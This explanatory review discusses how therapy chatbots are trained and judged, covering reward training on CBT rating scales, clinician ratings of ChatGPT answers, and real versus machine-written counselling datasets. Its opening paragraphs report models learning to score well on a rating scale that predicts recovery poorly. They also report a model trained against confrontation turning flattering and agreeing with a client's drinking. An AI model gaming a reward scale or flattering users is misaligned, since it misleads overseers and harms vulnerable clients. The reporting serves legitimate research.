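The judge gave AnnoMI's 110 good human sessions only 0.41, compared with 0.59 for the trained model. But those were motivational interviewing sessions marked as CBT, so they lost points for lacking an agenda and homework. The scores therefore don't show that a very small chatbot is a better counsellor than skilled people. Huang and colleagues showed that adding CBT jargon to replies doesn't raise the score, but every patient was simulated, and the clinicians used the same scale that the model had trained on. The study shows that a model can learn to do well on that scale, which predicts recovery only weakly.

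Rewards can also improve one quality while making another worse. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor should keep in mind the change the client came to consider, without arguing about it. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested the effect of discouraging only one kind of mistake during training. They collected three models' own replies to moments in AnnoMI when clients argue against changing. They then trained each model to avoid either confrontation, such as lecturing and warning, or giving in, which means dropping the goal to keep the client comfortable.

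Another language model compared the replies from before and after training at 142 new moments. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid confrontation, its new replies respected the client's position better than its old ones in 61% of comparisons, but kept to the goal better in only 40%. All three models became less persistent, and only two became more respectful. Training the models not to give in changed almost nothing, because they rarely gave in before training.

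One client in the test says he spreads five or six beers over an evening. Before training, the model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. After training, it replied "That's a good point" and agreed that how he drank mattered more than how much. A client might well rate the second reply higher.

Chen and colleagues also trained one model on a filtered set of replies that had scored well for both respect and persistence. It became no more respectful and less persistent, rated higher for persistence in only 35% of comparisons. Instructing the untrained model not to argue worked better. This made it more respectful in 81% of comparisons without a clear loss of persistence (45%, which was too close to 50% to count as a loss). However, persistence is hard to judge. Three people with counselling training barely agreed on it (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement),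 although their majority view matched the judge's in 76% of the cases they could decide.

Using scripted examples of bad counselling in training did not change how the models wrote, because the models already avoided such replies. Their writing changed only when training used examples of their own mistakes. Transcripts are a poor source of such examples because they record therapists' mistakes, and chatbots make different ones.

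### Could clinicians rate the model's own answers instead?

OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT in 2025. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped in ways that included writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers and advising on its behaviour. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, and trained the model further with their help.

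Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult messages and found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Some of that gain may come from GPT-5 being a better model generally. In OpenAI's automatic tests, the share of acceptable answers on psychosis, mania and similar problems rose from 27% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% with the update. On suicide and self-harm, it rose from 77% to 91%. But these tests measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own guides.

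The clinicians agreed on 71 to 77% of answers. If half of the answers were undesirable, two people guessing would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Collecting more ratings can average out individual clinicians' quirks, but it can't resolve a real disagreement about what a good reply is.

OpenAI's results cover emergencies and unhealthy attachment. They don't show whether someone with ordinary depression feels better after a month of talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that become clear only over time. This work has so far covered only self-harm and harm to others.

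Rating answers usually takes less expert time than rating sessions. An expert often needs more than an hour to review a one-hour session, according to *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, but can read a chatbot's answer in a minute or two. Once clinicians have checked an automatic judge, training costs little. Huang and colleagues put the cost of their main training run at about $700, most of it for the judge. Choosing the best 25 of 100 therapists, based on 50 clients each, would require outcome scores from 5,000 courses of therapy, which only a large health service or online provider is likely to have.

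Ratings also don't expose anyone's therapy sessions, but they can involve other private conversations. OpenAI, for example, uses data from real ChatGPT conversations to find where its models go wrong. A health service could select therapists by outcomes without sharing most clients' sessions. It could rank its therapists using questionnaire scores it already holds, then ask only the top quarter and their new clients for permission to use transcripts.

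No trial has shown that either method helps users recover. For crises, clinicians' ratings are probably the better choice, because a chatbot has to act differently from a therapist who can see the client the next morning. The case for transcripts is stronger in longer treatment for problems such as depression, where experts' opinions of a session predict recovery poorly. A therapist's record with 50 clients also contains information that raters could not supply.

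## Can role-played or machine-written sessions replace real ones?

Role-played and machine-written sessions can probably replace real ones for teaching a model the techniques that score well on rating scales. They are a poorer guide to how clients react. In machine-written conversations, the client's feelings usually depend less on what the counsellor has just said than in conversations between two people. But the best evidence for this compares machine-written conversations with human peer support, not therapy, and nobody has shown that the difference makes a trained chatbot worse.

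### What are the substitutes?

The table runs roughly from the collection closest to real care to the one furthest from it.

| Collection | Counsellor's side | Client's side | Conversations | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyDial | Professional counsellors, with edits | GPT-4o | 2,382 | 76 |
| KokoroChat | Counsellors and trainees | Counsellors and trainees playing a part | 6,589 | 91 |
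| AnnoMI | People performing a demonstration | People performing a demonstration | 133 | 73 |
| ESConv | Trained crowdworkers | People with a personal difficulty | 1,300 | 30 |
| SQPsychConv | Open language models | Open language models | 2,090 from each of seven models | 31–49 |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 31,577 | 32 |

PsyDial starts from real typed sessions on a Chinese counselling platform. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how PsyDial's makers hid every client message and had GPT-4o write replacements based on a problem that someone else had posted on a public forum. Counselling experts replaced identifying details in the counsellor's messages, and a model then reworded those messages to fit the new client. If PsyDial's makers processed the session with the woman in the car, her words would disappear, but her therapist would probably still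 ask what her sister would have said. GPT-4o would then have to invent a client with a sister, with access to the therapist's later messages.

In KokoroChat, professional and trainee counsellors role-played sessions by typing to each other in Japanese for an hour, and whoever played the client then scored the session on 20 items. Suzuki, Qi and Inaba (2026) point out in *Multilingual KokoroChat* that these scores let developers train on only the best sessions. However, the scores come from counsellors who were acting as clients, so they can't show whether a session would have helped someone in distress.

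AnnoMI's demonstrations also have a person on each side, but both people are performing for a camera. In ESConv, people described a personal difficulty to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The crowdworkers had learned to explore the problem, then offer comfort, then suggest action. These conversations are closer to support from a kind stranger than to therapy.

SQPsychConv is machine-written but based on data from real people. *Roleplaying with Structure* took the backgrounds and questionnaire scores of 2,090 people in two German cities, some with depression and some without, and turned them into plain English. Two language models then played client and therapist, and both were given this information. The data could not leave a controlled environment, so the researchers ran open models on their own machines.

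CACTUS is even further from real care. Its makers started with short descriptions of invented people and their negative thoughts. GPT-3.5 turned each description into an intake form and a treatment plan meant to lead the client to a healthier thought chosen in advance. GPT-4o then wrote both sides of the conversation in one go.

### Do machine-written clients react to their counsellors?

In November 2026, Gong and colleagues published the most detailed comparison so far. It covers ten collections: PsyDial, AnnoMI, ESConv, CACTUS, three other machine-written sets and three that the researchers generated. They used ESConv as the human benchmark because it was the only collection in which both speakers were real people and neither was playing a role.

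An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled every message with one of 38 emotions, and the researchers converted each emotion into a level of distress. In ESConv, 95% of conversations began with the client in a negative mood and 67% ended with the client in a positive one. Clients typically first felt clearly better 56% of the way through the conversation. After that, they were in a similarly good state in about half of their messages.

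The researchers then asked how much a counsellor's message helps to predict the client's next state. They measured this as

$$I(C_t;\, D_{t+1} \mid D_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the counsellor's strategy (such as a question or a suggestion), $D_t$ is the client's distress just before it (low, medium or high) and $D_{t+1}$ is the distress just after. The result, in bits, is the information that the counsellor's message adds once the client's current distress is known. Zero means that it adds nothing. The researchers also calculated it with the counsellor's emotion in place of the strategy.

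If conversations follow a script in which every counsellor gives advice and every client cheers up near the end, there will be a false link between the two, and advice will seem to cheer clients up. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled counsellors' messages among similar moments in the same fifth of a conversation and subtracted whatever link remained.

| Collection | Ends positive | Client's mood changes between messages | Link with counsellor's strategy (bits) | Link with counsellor's emotion (bits) |
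|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 67% | 39% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| PsyDial | 57% | 34% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| AnnoMI | 28% | 41% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| CACTUS | 78% | 21% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval (GPT-5, from published case reports) | 48% | 51% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial (two GPT-4 models, from forum posts) | 84% | 33% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain (several models working together) | 88% | 22% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
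| Researchers' own, one model | 61% | 24% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Researchers' own, two models | 20% | 12% | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Conversations in several of the machine-written sets end happily more often than the human ones do, but they differ in how often the client's mood changes along the way. The moods of CACTUS's clients change about half as often as those of ESConv's. In the set that two models wrote together, the client's mood never changed in 44% of conversations. PsychEval's clients change mood most often, because its makers told the model to write uneven emotions and some resistance.

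The counsellors in these sets also vary their strategies less. No strategy accounts for more than 24% of the helpers' messages in ESConv, whereas suggestions make up 49% in SimPsyDial and reassurance makes up 50% in the researchers' one-model set. Reassurance also seems to work less well in the one-model set, where distress fell after 39% of reassuring messages, compared with 45% in ESConv.

The sets differ most clearly on the emotional link, where every machine-written set scores well below ESConv. The strategy link is harder to interpret. CACTUS matches ESConv on it, which Gong and colleagues attribute to one model writing both sides from a plan. That explanation is plausible, but it means a high score can come from a good script as well as from good listening.

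ESConv is also an awkward benchmark for therapy because its helpers talk about their own experiences in 12% of their messages, something professional counsellors generally avoid. Compared with ESConv, distress develops differently in every other collection, including AnnoMI, where people speak both parts. AnnoMI's strategy link is less than a third of the figure for the machine-written CACTUS, so a low score on this measure isn't a reliable sign of machine writing.

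The study shows that machine-written conversations lack these links, but the links are tiny even in ESConv's human conversations. The helper's strategy supplies only 0.039 of the roughly 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely levels of distress. This fits earlier evidence that individual remarks predict little about how clients fare.

### Can better instructions fix this?

Gong and colleagues tried to fix each fault by adding instructions to the prompt. For each fault, GPT-4o wrote 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with the added instructions.

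Instructions about the overall course of a conversation helped. Asking for gradual recovery that followed from the discussion moved the first clear improvement from 26% to 38% of the way through the conversation, closer to ESConv's 56%. Positive endings rose from 53% to 58%. Giving each client different circumstances, such as few coping resources or a problem that could not be solved in one conversation, also made the mix of outcomes more like that of human conversations.

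Instructions about how one message should affect the next had almost no effect. When the researchers told the model that the client's emotions should improve after a warm reply from the counsellor and stay the same or worsen after a detached one, the link between the counsellor's last message and the client's emotions rose only from 0.001 to 0.002 bits. Asking for more varied strategies reduced the share of the two most common ones only from 80% to 79%.

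Newer models did no better. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none closed even 15% of the gap to ESConv on either link, and the instructions about recovery worked less consistently than with GPT-4o.

One possible reason is that the machine-written counsellors are too uniformly supportive. The prompt included instructions for the client to react badly to detached replies, but none for the counsellor to give such replies. If nearly every reply is kind, the client has few differences to react to. A developer could test this by having one model write counsellors who sometimes give ill-judged replies, and another write the clients' reactions without being told which replies are meant to be ill-judged.

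The prompts may also explain part of the problem. They describe a client who texts a crisis line but is reluctant to open up and sceptical of suggestions, and a counsellor who holds back advice. Such a client would probably stay distressed longer than the people in ESConv, who weren't in crisis.

### Emotions and conversational moves

In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared CACTUS with RealCBT, a set of 76 CBT sessions they collected from YouTube and Vimeo. They scored the emotional tone of every stretch of ten words using a dictionary that rates words as pleasant or unpleasant, calm or excited, and weak or powerful. Counsellors in RealCBT varied their tone more than those in CACTUS, who were more consistently positive. Clients in CACTUS also returned to their usual tone faster after an unpleasant moment.

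Some of these sessions are probably demonstrations, despite the name, because the researchers' search terms included "CBT role play" and the videos average 16 minutes. A dictionary of single words also doesn't distinguish "happy" from "not happy".

Wang and colleagues also report that the emotional course of a CACTUS client barely correlates with that of a RealCBT client (0.014), and take this as a failure to imitate real clients. But two RealCBT clients correlate just as weakly (0.015). The correlation between two CACTUS clients (0.215) is more informative. Their sessions resemble one another more than human sessions do, so thousands more would probably add less variety than one would expect from their number.

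Baldo and colleagues show that models writing whole sessions rarely teach or practise skills. Human clinicians did so, for example with slow breathing, in 8.3% of their turns, compared with 0.3% for models leading a session with a simulated client. The models would continue an exercise that a human clinician had begun, but hardly ever started one. They offered interpretations in 14% of turns, while the clinicians did so in 3%.

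Some of this gap comes from the instructions, which limited the models to two sentences and one task per turn, leaving little room to teach. The human sessions were also spoken, whereas the models could only use text.

### What can invented sessions do better?

Machine-written sessions do well on standard ratings. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which synthetic or partly synthetic sessions matched or beat real ones on measures such as the working alliance. Human raters in the MentalChat16K experiment also tended to prefer the models trained on synthetic material.

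Dividing the writing among several models can also improve machine-written sessions. In *MAGneT*, one model plans the session and five others each draft a reply using a different technique, such as reflection or questioning. Another model chooses which techniques to use, and a last one combines the drafts. Experts preferred these sessions to those from the strongest earlier method in 77% of comparisons, and found them more authentic in 30 out of 34. A small Llama model trained on them scored 6.9% higher on CBT skills than models trained on earlier synthetic sets. All of these comparisons were between machine-written sessions, though, so they don't show how MAGneT compares with real therapy.

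*Roleplaying with Structure* comes closer to that comparison. Trained psychotherapists compared answers from a model trained on SQPsychConv with answers from one trained on Psych8k, which consists of reworded real sessions. They preferred the SQPsychConv model's answers, though they often called it a tie. Both models answered only single messages, so the test could not show how either would handle a whole session.

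Machine-written sessions are also faster to produce than role-played ones. Each KokoroChat session took two counsellors an hour, which adds up to more than 13,000 hours of their time. A typical SQPsychConv conversation took about three minutes to generate on four graphics processors.

Developers can also decide what the sessions contain. Zhou and colleagues wrote DiaCBT as complete five-session courses of therapy, and real collections often lack complete courses. A developer can add rare emergencies, leave out harmful replies, or depart from ordinary therapy where a chatbot needs to, as Therabot's team did. Clients don't have to share anything, and a leak wouldn't expose anyone if the people in the sessions are entirely invented.

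### Should the sessions resemble real ones?

Role-played or machine-written sessions can probably replace the counsellor's side of a real session more easily than the client's. Therapists vary in their results, so counsellors' replies are not worth copying just because they are real. But a chatbot will talk to real people, so its training data needs to show how they behave. If invented clients accept every suggestion by the third message, the model gets no training on clients who go quiet, change the subject or agree only to be polite.

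Current methods seem to imitate clients less well than counsellors. Wang and colleagues found that CACTUS's counsellors resembled human counsellors more closely than its clients resembled human clients. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, real questionnaire data improved the therapist's skills in dialogues from six of the seven models but hardly changed the clients. PsyDial keeps the real counsellor and replaces the client, which makes sense for privacy but removes the reactions a model most needs to learn from.

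Role-play between trained counsellors may be the best compromise. Both speakers are human and can respond to each other, no real client's secrets are exposed, and the one playing the client knows from experience how clients behave. The ten-collection study did not include KokoroChat, so it doesn't show whether role-players react to each other more than language models do. Counsellors playing clients might also be unusually cooperative, since they know what their colleague is trying to do.

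Writing sessions to a standard of good practice also works only if the standard is good. CACTUS includes only dialogues that GPT-3.5 scored at least 5 out of 6 on average for CBT skills. Later researchers used similar scales to compare models trained on such data. Ratings of technique predict recovery poorly, so high scores at both stages don't show whether clients would recover.

Ratings by language models can't settle whether these sessions can replace real ones. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, four models gave the therapists nearly perfect scores, while two psychotherapists were more critical. The larger models agreed with one another much more than with the psychotherapists, so using several as judges adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Human experts aren't a perfect standard either, and these two agreed only moderately (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement).

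The case against synthetic sessions has the same weakness, since a language model also labelled the emotions in the ten-collection study. Its labels matched those of two other models in 67 to 70% of cases, but this check did not involve people.

### What can still leak or go wrong?

The privacy risk depends on what the invented sessions are based on. CACTUS's clients began as fictional characters, so its sessions can't reveal a real client's secrets. In PsyDial, GPT-4o replaced every word the client typed, but the counsellors' replies were written to real people and can repeat what they said. If a reply mentions a missed birthday party, the client's sister could still recognise the session.

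SQPsychConv carries a smaller risk. Its source records contain no names or conversations, but they include age, education, work, number of children and the age at which depression began. A dialogue can repeat an unusual combination of these, and models with web access have identified people from interviews without names. Readers would have trouble telling the true details from the invented ones, which gives some protection. The researchers say their method does not leak sensitive data, but the main text of the paper reports no attempt to trace a dialogue back to a person. Such a test would be worth doing because all the dialogues are public, while access to the original records is restricted.

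The other danger is that a trained model inherits the faults of the model that wrote its data. Qi's study suggests this happens, since the models trained on synthetic dialogues hardly ever gave brief listening responses. A language model can repeat the same mistake in 30,000 sessions, whereas human counsellors' mistakes vary.

Gong and colleagues found other faults when they generated their own data. Models playing the client sometimes began to talk like the counsellor, and pairs of models often kept talking until the software stopped them. The choice of model also affected how the client's emotions changed during the conversation more than its topic or length did. If a developer uses one model for every session, that model's tendencies will therefore influence the emotional pattern of every client.

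Human checking removes some of these faults. Experts reviewing DiaCBT kept 2,613 of 3,600 generated segments, or 73%, and the researchers reworded therapists' questions that the model had made too simple. Using several models to write the sessions, as in SQPsychConv, should also reduce the effect of any one model's patterns, but it won't remove patterns that all the models share.

Even translating a collection can change what a model learns from it. When Suzuki and colleagues translated KokoroChat with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked 7 sessions from the English version and 24 from the Chinese. The losses are small, but the blocked sessions may well have dealt with the most serious troubles, which a supportive chatbot most needs to handle well.
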